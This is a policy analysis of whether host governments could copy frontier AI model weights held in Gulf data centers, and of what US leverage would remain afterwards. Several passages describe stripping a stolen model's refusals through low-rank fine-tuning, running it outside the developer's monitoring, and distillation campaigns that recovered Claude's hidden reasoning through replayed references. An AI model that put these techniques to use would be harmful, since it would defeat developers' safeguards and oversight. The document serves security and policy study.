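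The objection seems right about weights, but limited. When every shipment needed a license, Commerce could demand security reports and hold back the next shipment if it didn't get them. It has lost most of that influence over approved recipients. But the earlier conditions bound the companies that received chips, not the UAE's intelligence services. The host government could still have entered a G42 data center that passed every inspection.

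Defenders of the rule could reply that a close ally has more to lose from being caught, at least while relations are good. The diffusion rule was more cautious because it treated weight theft as a risk even in allied countries.

### The November rule and Trump's tax threat

The November rule addresses one of Just Security's complaints. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement can apply to chips already installed if their use changes, so it restores a limit on Chinese access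 to data centers in the UAE.

The rule does nothing comparable for weights. An Emirati agency that copied an American model would not be renting computing power, and the UAE is not one of the embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule only as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls. For the UAE, Holland & Knight describes a license requirement with an exception for approved entities, much like the July arrangement.

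The new control may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. In its announcement, the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Morrison Foerster notes that the public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

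On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, Trump told reporters he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad "because China will take all of them", according to Republic World's *‘China Will Take All Of Them’*. He then said they could build abroad but would pay a "tremendous tax", as *Trump Threatens "Tremendous Tax" On US Companies Building AI Data Centres Overseas* reports. He gave no rate or start date and said he had not discussed the idea with his administration.

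*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about US policy could help Gulf technology companies. The threatened tax creates no legal duty without a bill or an order. If it were enacted and large enough, it could do more to keep American developers' weights in the United States than any rule now in force, because training in the UAE would lose much of its cost advantage. It would also conflict with the July rule, which made it easier for eight American companies to equip data centers in the UAE.

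### What the host's own law can demand

A data center in Abu Dhabi is under Emirati law even if Americans own every server in it. As in most countries, prosecutors in the UAE can authorize searches and seize equipment in a criminal investigation. A customer's use of a model could be enough to make the servers evidence, even if prosecutors don't suspect the developer.

A developer would not be protected from a criminal search by setting up its local company in Abu Dhabi Global Market, because federal criminal law still applies in the UAE's financial free zones. Doing so could help in a contract dispute with the owner of the building, since the zone has its own courts and a commercial law based on English common law.

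The state has wider powers in an emergency, because the UAE constitution provides for martial law. The constitution also allows the state to take private property for the public benefit if it pays fair compensation. A court would find it much harder to value a secret copy of a model, which the developer might not be able to prove existed, than a building or a rack of servers.

Data localization laws usually cover customers' information, not weights, but they can still lead developers to deploy finished models in the host country. A 2019 UAE federal law, for example, generally requires health data to stay in the country, so a hospital there may need a model that runs on local servers. That would make it harder to keep the final checkpoint in the developer's home country.

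Keeping control of the master key in the United States also helps against a lawful order, because an Emirati court can't make the site manager use a key the manager doesn't have. The court could still fine the company, detain the manager or order the site to stay powered on while investigators examine the machines. A developer should therefore decide in advance which orders its staff will obey, so that no one in Abu Dhabi is left to choose between American instructions and local law.

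### Data embassies

A treaty could put some data beyond the reach of these powers. A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that holds another country's data, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known agreement of this kind in June 2017. Estonia wanted copies of its essential government records outside its borders in case of an invasion or a major cyberattack, and Luxembourg provided space in a secure data center.

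Under that agreement, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian server area without Estonia's permission, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure. The two governments modeled these protections on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies and their archives. They still needed a separate treaty because a server room in someone else's data center is not clearly part of a diplomatic mission.

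An American developer in the Gulf would be in a different position from Estonia, which stores its own state records with a fellow member of the European Union and NATO. Frontier weights belong to a private company, which has no diplomatic immunity. The United States and the UAE would have to agree to extend protection to the company's servers, or the US government would have to take formal responsibility for the site.

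Saudi Arabia has considered a broader version. In April 2025, its communications regulator published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that proposed three types of hub. A foreign government could operate a private hub for its own data. A company could run an extended hub under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with the kingdom. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country. Extended and virtual hubs come closest to what an AI company would need, but a draft law gives the company no rights.

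The UAE has also shown interest. Its February 2025 framework with France on AI cooperation mentions virtual data embassies in both countries, but this is a statement of intent and much less specific than the treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg.

Immunity would be most useful against ordinary legal demands. A prosecutor could not seize the servers as evidence, a creditor could not have a court impound them, and a regulator could not order the building's owner to let inspectors in. Staff would have legal grounds to refuse such demands, and the US government could treat forced entry as a treaty breach, not just a dispute with a company. A good agreement would also require enough notice before it ended for the developer to erase every machine while immunity still applied.

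A data embassy's legal protection would do much less against secret access, because an intelligence service doesn't ask for permission. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. The building had diplomatic protection, but the Soviet Union had supplied the labor and much of the concrete. A data embassy built by local contractors would be open to the same kind of attack.

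A treaty also cannot stop force while it is happening. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's leaders endorsed the takeover. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran had violated its obligations and had to release the hostages, but Iran held them until January 1981. Copying the weights at a data center could take only minutes, far less time than the court took to rule.

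## What could a host do with a copied model, and for how long would the copy matter?

A government that has copied the weights holds the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it can't use them until it has machines to run them on. The copy's value depends mostly on how many chips the host has and how soon it could otherwise get an equally good model.

### What it takes to run the weights

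RAND listed two things a thief would still need, computing power and the architecture. In practice, the host would also need a few smaller things, including the tokenizer, a file of a few megabytes that matches each token number to a piece of text. Without it, the model takes in and produces only numbers. The host would also need serving software, which loads the weights, groups requests from many users and keeps working data for each conversation in memory. Free programs do this for many published models. A model with an unusual architecture would need some new code, unless the host copied the developer's code too. An inference server stores all of this alongside the weights, and a training site has at least the tokenizer and the code that defines the layers.

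In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo says a thief also needs some understanding of machine learning, but calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. Getting a model to perform well takes more care than just getting it to run. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that outside companies may serve published models at reduced quality, which would lower the models' test scores. A host without the developer's documentation could easily have similar problems at first.

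The UAE has people who could do the work. K2 V2, one of the open models in the earlier comparison of training phases, comes from a university in Abu Dhabi.

### From one server to a 200-megawatt site

Nvidia lists 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 20 TB of GPU memory for one GB300 NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, puts usable memory at 278 GB per GPU, which gives the same total. Eight of these GPUs can hold the 2 TB model from the earlier examples with about 220 GB left for conversations, so a rack could hold nine copies, or one copy with 18 TB to spare.

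The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts. If each rack takes about 140 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking:

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts ≈ 1,400 racks, or about 100,000 GPUs

SemiAnalysis puts all-in power at 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, or 153 kilowatts per rack, which would reduce the number to about 1,300.

The number of copies that fit in memory says little about how much work they can do. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² for this model. Each GPU can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it reaches only a fraction of that while generating text. At 10%, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning:

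0.1 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 125 tokens per second per GPU

| What the host has | Copies that fit | Tokens per second | Conversations at 50 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 GPUs | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| One GB300 rack | 9 | 9,000 | 180 |
| A 200-megawatt site | About 12,600 | 12.6 million | About 250,000 |

A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would run faster because it needs fewer operations per token. The host could also round each weight so that it takes up half a byte instead of 2 bytes. The model would then barely fit on two GPUs, with some loss of quality.

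A host that secretly copies the weights can't use the developer's machines, so it has to run the model on its own chips. Twenty conversations would be enough for an intelligence unit searching foreign software for flaws, but not for a whole government. A shortage of chips might not last long in the UAE, whose government agencies can import advanced chips without a license.

A host that seizes the site openly gets enough capacity for a national service, at least until parts fail and it can't get American replacements. In that case, the weights may not be the largest part of what it gains. Training the example model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 of these GPUs could do in about 18 days at 30% of their top speed. Having the weights would save the host those 18 days and the much longer time it would need to collect the data and learn the methods.

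### Which uses need training expertise

| Use | Chips | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the weights to a third state | None | Almost none |
| Running the model without the developer's restrictions | One server or more | Inference and light fine-tuning |
| Using the model for AI research | Many, for experiments | Inference, plus a research team |
| Training the model further | At least a rack, usually many | Continued training |

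A developer limits what customers do with a model by monitoring their requests and training the model to refuse some of them. Nevo points out that a thief who runs the model independently avoids the monitoring and can remove the refusals through fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning of this kind needs little more hardware than inference. A common method leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

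*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains 268 million weights. If *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, together they contain about 524,000 weights, or 0.2% as many. The optimizer state covers only these new weights, so the host doesn't need the 14 TB training state.

One rack could hold the training state and gradients for further training that changes every weight of the example model, but a run of useful length would need many racks. The host would also need good data, practice tasks with reliable graders and engineers who can tell why a run is going wrong. Without them, the model's knowledge would stop at the date its training data ends. A host that copied an unfinished checkpoint would depend on this expertise even more, since it would have to finish training the model first.

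A host with few chips and no research program might gain most by trading the weights to a third state. That state could offer weapons, money or diplomatic support for a copy on a pocket-sized drive, and it might have far more chips and engineers than the host. But the host couldn't take the copy back or stop the recipient from sharing it, and every additional holder would make discovery more likely.

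Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and to advance its research on model architecture. Anthropic could see this because the requests went through its service. A host running a copy could do the same work unobserved, but it would benefit only if it had a serious program to build models.

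### How fast a copy falls behind

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while developers keep releasing better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In the scores Epoch AI published in 2026, the record rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, about 1.1 points a month. Models from OpenAI and Google set at least six new records in that period, about one every six weeks. Many of these leads were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5's score, for instance, could be anywhere from 155 to 166.

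A copy could still be useful after losing first place at six weeks. For a government that can't or won't buy access, a better measure of how long it matters is the time until an equally good model is available for free. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and 7 points.

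The lag may be longer than four months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by these scores the open model was at least five months behind. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. That would raise the four-month estimate to nearly eight months, though poor hosting of the open models could exaggerate the gap. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

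If open models trail by four to eight months, the time before the host could download an equivalent depends on when it made the copy:

| When the host copies the model | With a four-month lag | With an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 11 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 5 months |

The first row applies mainly to training sites, which hold unreleased models, and it assumes that the copied version is already close to the finished one. All the estimates also assume that companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, a copy would keep its value longer.

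In the August 2024 interview, Nevo says theft might give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". That may still be true of a state that would otherwise have to build everything itself. The claim is harder to defend for a state that can run open models, because it can now use a free model that is months behind the frontier.

### When an old model still matters

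A copy with a lead of four to eight months over open models could stay ahead of them for an entire crisis. If a host seized a site during a war, or broke with Washington for some other reason, American companies would probably cut off its access to their services at the same time, leaving it with the copy and whatever open models it had downloaded. The effects of what the host did while the copy was ahead, such as breaking into foreign networks or solving a difficult problem in weapons design, might last much longer than the lead.

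Nevo's own main concern is misuse, and the risk of misuse depends little on how a model ranks against others. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

This argument is strongest for capabilities that are hard to defend against, such as help with biological weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders with newer models can find and fix many of the flaws that an older model would exploit, although many organizations are slow to install the fixes. Once open models have the same dangerous capability, the stolen copy adds much less to the total risk, because anyone can download the equivalent. So the extra danger from a copy lasts for months if open models keep up, and possibly for years if their developers withhold that capability.

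### Buying access or downloading a model

A friendly government can often get what it wants by paying for access. A customer gets support, regular improvements and each new model when it comes out, so for everyday work paid access is better than a copy that never changes. But the developer may see the customer's requests, the developer's restrictions still apply, and either the developer or the US government can end the service. A host might steal the weights as insurance against losing access, even if it intended to remain a customer.

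Open models give a host similar independence without the risk of being caught. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that earned Anthropic much of its revenue. A ministry that wants to summarize documents or write software on its own servers probably has little reason to steal a model. A stolen model would help most with the hardest tasks, where a lag of a few months matters most.

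### Distillation

A host could also try to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. It is a normal technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that it doesn't require the original model's code or weights. The weaker model might be an open model that already performs well.

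In February 2026, three American developers said that others were distilling their models without permission. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Lawfare describes an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account, describing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare also reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Anthropic's September report extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers.

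| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Letter to lawmakers, on April 22 to June 5 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026, on May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts at its peak.

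Anthropic used its own records to attribute these campaigns, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the companies it names and supports export controls against China. The NSA, CISA and the FBI made similar accusations on September 8, warning that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, Financial Express reports.

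A distilled model is a separate model that has learned some of the original's behavior, and it usually performs less well. A White House memo from April 2026, quoted by Asia Times, says that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Anthropic says they are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. Theft can have a similar result, because a thief can remove the original's safeguards.

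Stolen weights would also make a much better teacher than a paid service. A student that learns from recorded text sees only the token that the teacher chose at each position. Training lowers the usual loss, −ln *q*(*x*), where *q* is the student's probability for that token *x*. Someone with the weights can see the probability *p* that the teacher gave to every possible token, and can train the student to match them all by lowering:

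−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, typically 100,000 tokens or more, so the student learns much more from each position. A host running its own copy can also read the model's full reasoning directly. Anthropic's service normally withholds the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the text by presenting that reference in a new session, which Anthropic is now trying to prevent.

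The host would need chips to generate training data with the copied model, though. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total was about 300 billion. At the speeds estimated earlier, a seized 200-megawatt site could generate that much in about seven hours. One rack would take 13 months, and one server nearly ten years. A host with the weights but only a few servers might collect training data faster by buying access to the model, as long as the developer didn't notice.

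A company distilling a model can also switch to a new version as soon as it is released, while a thief would have to steal the new weights. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

Neither distillation nor buying access works for a model that the developer keeps to itself or offers only to a few customers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the public. If a developer trained or ran a model like that abroad, the host could, by copying it, get an ability that it couldn't buy, download or distill.

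## Does US control of the weights still matter once a local copy could exist?

US control of the weights lasts only while the host government has no usable copy. Supporters of American data centers in the Gulf often treat location as secondary because the developer holds the weights, and US law applies to the developer, its staff and its chip suppliers wherever the building is. They argue that a host that seized the site would gain little, because Washington could cut off everything that makes the site useful. Apart from the claim about the weights, much of this would remain true after a theft.

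### The case that location is secondary

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped lead the talks on the 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, said the agreements would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region". He also promised rigorous guarantees against unauthorized access. According to a critical commentary in ChinaTalk, the administration believes that American companies will control the computing power there indefinitely.

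Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* describes a similar division, in which the Gulf states hold much of the infrastructure and the United States holds the most sensitive parts, including advanced chips and large models. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord who owns the building and supplies the power, while a tenant brings the chips, models and customers.

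The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that computing equipment accounts for most of a data center's capital cost and is priced similarly worldwide, so local land and labor make little difference to the total. A developer that lost a site could rebuild elsewhere for a similar price if it could get the chips and electricity. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that no single place gives a state control of computing power, which depends on chips, software, energy and data centers. A host that seized a data center would have only some of these. But CSIS concludes that outside pressure is also limited and conditional, which weakens US leverage too.

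Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that Washington "retains considerable leverage" because no other country can supply a comparable computing ecosystem. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommends using that leverage to attach conditions to further chip sales, such as requiring Gulf states to invest less in Chinese AI.

The conclusion that a host would gain little by seizing a data center comes from combining these writers' points and adding a premise about the weights. None of them states it outright.

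### Why the weights are different

The United States can still withhold chips, technical help and new models, but neither it nor the developer could recall a copy of the weights that the host already has. An order to the developer would therefore have no effect on that copy. The landlord comparison also fails here, because a landlord can't duplicate a tenant's furniture.

The host may also find the weights and the chips to run them at the same site. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that less democratic governments with large data centers "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He considers this less dangerous than China developing its own AI, since running frontier models doesn't give a country the ability to advance them. He accepts that such sites could help democracies compete with China, but on balance he advises caution.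 Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has more to gain from Stargate UAE.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a Foreign Policy article, warn that some of America's most sensitive intellectual property could leak to its adversaries. The article doesn't mention weights, but a frontier model's weights would surely count. They would let American companies build some data centers with Gulf partners but not move their largest and most sophisticated operations to the Gulf. They would also limit Emirati companies to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. *Situational Awareness*, an online summary of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, argues more bluntly that building AI clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies risks the theft of the weights.

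These critics may still think Washington has leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say it can drive a hard bargain because China can't export enough advanced chips. Egan makes the strongest claim about US leverage, yet wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. Her two views are consistent if leverage over supplies doesn't protect information that someone can copy. The main disagreement is therefore whether a developer should rely on that leverage to protect its weights. The answer depends on whether the host has a copy and who knows about it.

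### No copy exists

If the host has no copy, withdrawing access works as supporters expect. The developer blocks the host's accounts, revokes the keys and shuts down any local servers that hold the model. The host loses that model, its updates, the engineers who support it and every later version. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, argued that American cloud companies should at least have "the off-switch" for chips in the UAE, which would be most useful when the host has no copy. ChinaTalk points out that the host can also cut the power. That would deny the developer the site but wouldn't give the host the model.

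How much a cut-off hurts depends on the host's alternatives. Fast Company (2025) reports that David Sacks, who led the 2025 talks with Krishnan, argued that withholding chips would drive the Gulf states "into the arms of China". If he was right, Washington would lose a partner by cutting off the host, and the host might doubt that Washington would go through with it. Schneider replied that the Gulf's real alternative was no chips at all.

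The figures from that year support Schneider's view. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites projections of about 400,000 Huawei AI chips for all of 2025, while the United States was reportedly offering the UAE alone 500,000 better Nvidia chips a year. Chinese output may have grown since. A Middle East Institute primer takes a middle position, arguing that the Gulf states could still pursue their AI ambitions without the United States, but by a longer and more complex route involving China.

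For deterrence to work, the host has to believe that Washington will cut it off if it breaks the agreement and leave its access alone if it doesn't. The developer also has to be able to act quickly. If Washington issued a public ultimatum with a 30-day deadline, a host that had never considered stealing the model would have a reason to copy it and a month to do so. Removing the weights from the site before making the threat would be safer, although the removal would also warn the host.

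### A copy exists and Washington knows

Once the host has copied the model, withdrawing access can't stop the host from using it. Withdrawal would still end the developer's service, updates and technical support, so the host would have to fix problems on its own. The copy would also fall behind newer models within months, as described earlier.

If the developer knows about the theft, it can test its own identical copy to see how well the model finds software flaws or helps with weapons research, then warn the people most at risk. If the host has an unfinished checkpoint, the developer can work out how much more training the host would need to make it useful.

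Since Washington can't undo the theft, it would have to deter what the host might do next, such as attacking someone with the model, giving it to a third state or copying its successor. For that to work, the host must still have something to lose. If Washington imposed every available penalty on the first day, the host would have less to lose by trading the weights to China or Russia. Washington would do better to apply penalties in stages, stopping new chip deliveries after a theft and keeping financial sanctions in reserve in case the host passed the model on.

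The US couldn't verify that the host had destroyed every copy of the weights, because the host could hand over some drives and keep others. Lifting sanctions in return for deletion would therefore be a poor bargain unless the host also accepted obligations that inspectors could check, such as removing the chips it used to run the model.

Washington might also be unwilling to share its evidence if it learned of the copy from a spy or an intercepted message. Other governments would then have to take the accusation on trust, and some might refuse to join the sanctions.

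### A copy may exist and nobody outside can tell

After a few years of training abroad, Washington might have no sign of a theft and no way to rule one out. A clean inspection would provide only limited reassurance. To see why, suppose there are 100 sites like this and the hosts of 20 have copied a model. Inspectors find suspicious signs at 30% of the sites where a theft occurred and, by mistake, at 5% of the others:

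| | Suspicious signs | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host copied the model | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Host copied nothing | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Finding no signs of theft lowers the probability that a host stole the weights only from 20% to about 16%. If Washington punished every host that showed suspicious signs, four in ten of those punished would be innocent. These rates are invented because nobody has published real ones, but weak detection produces both problems.

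This uncertainty also weakens threats made for other reasons. Suppose Washington threatens to cut off a host's access unless it stops passing chips to a Chinese company. In arbitrary units, a cut-off is worth 10 to Washington if the host has no copy and 2 if it has one. It costs Washington 8 in lost business and goodwill. If *q* is the probability that Washington assigns to a copy, carrying out the threat is worthwhile only when:

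(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 2 > 8

If Washington is sure there is no copy, the left side is 10 and the threat is believable. If Washington thinks the probability of a copy is 30%, the left side falls to 7.6 and it would do better to back down. The tipping point is 25%. Suspicion is enough to weaken the threat even without a theft, because a host that has taken nothing would still suffer from a cut-off, but can expect Washington to hesitate if it knows of these doubts.

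A host that has not copied the weights may then have little reason to prove it. Full inspections would reassure Washington, but they would also make its threats more effective. Leaving the question open is dangerous for the host too. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might have banned weapons, but American investigators concluded in 2004 that it had no stockpiles when the United States invaded. A host could similarly suffer for a copy it never made. If Washington punished hosts on suspicion alone, they would also gain less by not copying the weights.

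The numbers may overstate how useful a hidden copy would be in peacetime. If the developer withdrew a model and Emirati ministries and hospitals kept using it, the theft would be obvious. To keep the secret, the host would have to let most of its users lose access and run the copy only for a small, trusted group, so a cut-off would still hurt. The threat of a cut-off loses most of its force in a war or a complete break with Washington, when the host no longer minds revealing the copy.

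Deterrence would work better if the penalties depended on conduct that Washington can observe. Washington may never prove that someone copied a model, but it can prove that the host refused entry to inspectors, blocked remote checks or removed a server without permission. The agreement could set a penalty for each of these in advance, such as stopping chip deliveries until the checks resume. The host would then be penalized for making a copy harder to rule out, whether or not it had copied anything.

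### Would a host risk the relationship?

Supporters can reply that a government with so much invested in the partnership wouldn't risk it for one model. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown they clearly prefer American technology by working with American companies and investing in US infrastructure. The American Security Project reports that Humain, the Saudi AI company, promised to divest from China to win American trust, as G42 had done before it.

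This is a good argument against open seizure in normal times, because the host would be certain to damage the relationship. With covert copying, the host pays only if someone finds out and Washington responds. A host that weighs only these costs would copy the model if:

*B* > *p* × *c* × *L*

The host is deterred if its expected loss from copying the weights is greater than the benefit of the copy. The expected loss is the loss from the full US penalty, multiplied by the probability that Washington detects the theft and the probability that it then imposes the penalty. Suppose the penalty would end a relationship worth 20 times as much to the host as the copy. If Washington would certainly respond, a detection probability above 5% is enough to deter the host. If the host expects a response only half the time, the detection probability has to be above 10%. If the host puts the detection probability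 at 3%, copying is worth the risk in either case.

There are reasons to think *p* could be low. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, wrote that the US program for approving foreign data centers in advance would reduce the risks only if the government set the right conditions and enforced them well, and the US has since repealed that program. According to ChinaTalk, Sacks said an auditor could verify that chips were in place by visiting the data center and counting the server racks. He was talking about smuggled chips, which a count might reveal, but a count would not detect a copied model because copying doesn't move any hardware.

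The host may also doubt that Washington would respond. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a habit of spying on US citizens, and that the United States expanded its AI partnership with them anyway. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings under US pressure, but Egan and Lawfare both report that they went to another investment fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, the official who also controls G42. A promise not to copy weights would be even harder to check than a divestment.

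The benefit of a local copy might be larger than a few months' lead suggests. Sheikh Tahnoun is reportedly a "true believer" in artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at every task. He might therefore badly want a copy as insurance against losing access, but he would also have more reason to protect the partnership that supplies the next model.

The relationship should deter repeated theft better than a single theft. If each theft carries a 5% chance of detection, a host that copies eight successive models has a 34% chance of being caught at least once. A government that wants the latest model every few months can avoid this risk by paying for access, but one that wants a single copy for a crisis faces the 5% risk only once.

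### What Washington keeps after it loses exclusivity

| What the United States controlled | After the host has a usable copy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive possession of the model | Lost permanently | Nobody can recall the copy |
| The power to withdraw that model | Lost for the host's copy | Other customers still depend on the developer |
| Later models | Kept | The host could copy those too if they come to the site |
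| The developer's expertise | Mostly kept | Training abroad exposes some of it |
| Replacement chips | Kept while other suppliers can't match them | Installed chips keep working |
| Sanctions | Kept | They also hurt American interests |

A chip embargo would work slowly. If a host seized a site with 100,000 GPUs and one in ten failed each year, about 73,000 would still work after three years, enough to run roughly 9,200 copies of the trillion-weight model, down from 12,600. Network or cooling failures could reduce that number faster. The Strategist's *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* notes that the chips depend on American servicing and the platforms on proprietary software, so the host might also struggle to repair and update the system.

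A copied model also gives the host a wider choice of chips. Silicon Canals reports that Humain has bought chips from Qualcomm and Groq that are designed to run finished models, and argues that only the Nvidia order really serves Humain's ambitions. Qualcomm and Groq are American too, so Washington could stop those sales. But another country could more easily supply chips good enough to run a model than chips for training a new one at the frontier. An embargo would therefore do more to stop the host from building a successor than from using its copy.

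The developer's staff know why they chose a design, which experiments failed and how to train the next model. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If so, a host with only the weights would lack much of what it needed to keep up. Washington can use sanctions to forbid American engineers from helping the host. It has less control over foreign employees who leave the company, and none over knowledge the host has already obtained from code at the site.

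The US government also has strong leverage over the developers. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic would not give up American capital and its established sources of computing power to move abroad. The same reasoning suggests that a developer would obey an order to stop serving a host, though it might challenge the order in court first. When the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a judge issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the company was likely to win on several independent grounds. The government appealed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. Developers can also lobby against a cut-off. Just Security describes how AI companies persuaded Washington that it shared their interest in selling technology abroad. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi would have an obvious reason to ask the government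 to delay a cut-off.

Sanctions would be Washington's broadest response, but the Gulf could retaliate or cause damage simply by exporting less. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that Taiwan makes more than 70% of the world's advanced chips and generates over 40% of its electricity from gas, much of it from Qatar. Qatar also supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. A confrontation with Qatar could therefore disrupt the supply of the chips that give the United States its leverage. The UAE has a different kind of protection, since it invests heavily in American data centers and has supported the US campaign against Iran.

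That leaves later models as the most useful thing Washington can withhold, because the host's copy loses value each time a better model appears. If a developer trained the next model at the same site with the same protection, the host could copy those weights too, and a threat to withhold them would have little force.
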